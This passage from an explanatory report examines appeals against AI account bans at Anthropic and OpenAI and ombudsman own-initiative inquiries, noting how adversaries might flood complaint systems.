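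According to Anthropic's support page, users must be logged in to the banned account to use the appeal form. This keeps out strangers and ties each appeal to an account, though not to a person. A scammer with fifty accounts could file fifty appeals, but opening a new account is probably easier. Someone with years of saved conversations has good reason to appeal. Legitimate users may therefore make up a larger share of appellants here than in a benefits system, at least until developers make it harder to open new accounts.

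Anthropic also lets many banned users log in to export their data, so a wrong ban leaves less harm for an appeal to undo. ChatGPT users who complained in November 2026 said they had lost their conversations along with their subscriptions. Minfin's *Власники платних підписок ChatGPT втрачають доступ до акаунтів* (2026) reports that OpenAI's support staff told one of them that such cases need individual review. But *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), a Russian-language report, describes a customer of about four years who said OpenAI had automatically refused his two appeals, one within a few minutes and the other in about a minute. These are users' own claims. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many people are affected, and nobody has established how many of the bans were mistaken.

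### Investigations that nobody has to request

Only 3.5% of the accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 led to an appeal, and a limited appeal does not directly help people who don't use it. An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, can help them if the law allows investigations without a complaint. The public services ombudsman for Wales has had this "own-initiative" power since 2019. Haines reports in *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints* that she opened an inquiry into homelessness in 2022 and one into carers' needs in 2024, and that in October 2025 she was planning a third, on damp and disrepair in social housing.

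The ombudsman chooses the subject and sample of its own inquiries, so an adversary can't flood them, and tenants who would never write a complaint can still benefit. mySociety wants ombudsmen to shift towards these collective fixes as complaints increase. But two inquiries in six years is slow, and the same office handles the individual cases. It received a record 3,500 complaints in the year before the hearing that Haines covered, 10% more than the year before, and its legal director blamed AI tools for part of the surge. New cases had to queue, and the average investigation took 53 weeks. The office asked for a 5.4% budget increase, including 2.4 percentage points to meet the extra demand, and warned that a funding cut could jeopardise its own-initiative work. An adversary could still delay an inquiry by sending enough complaints to keep the investigators busy.
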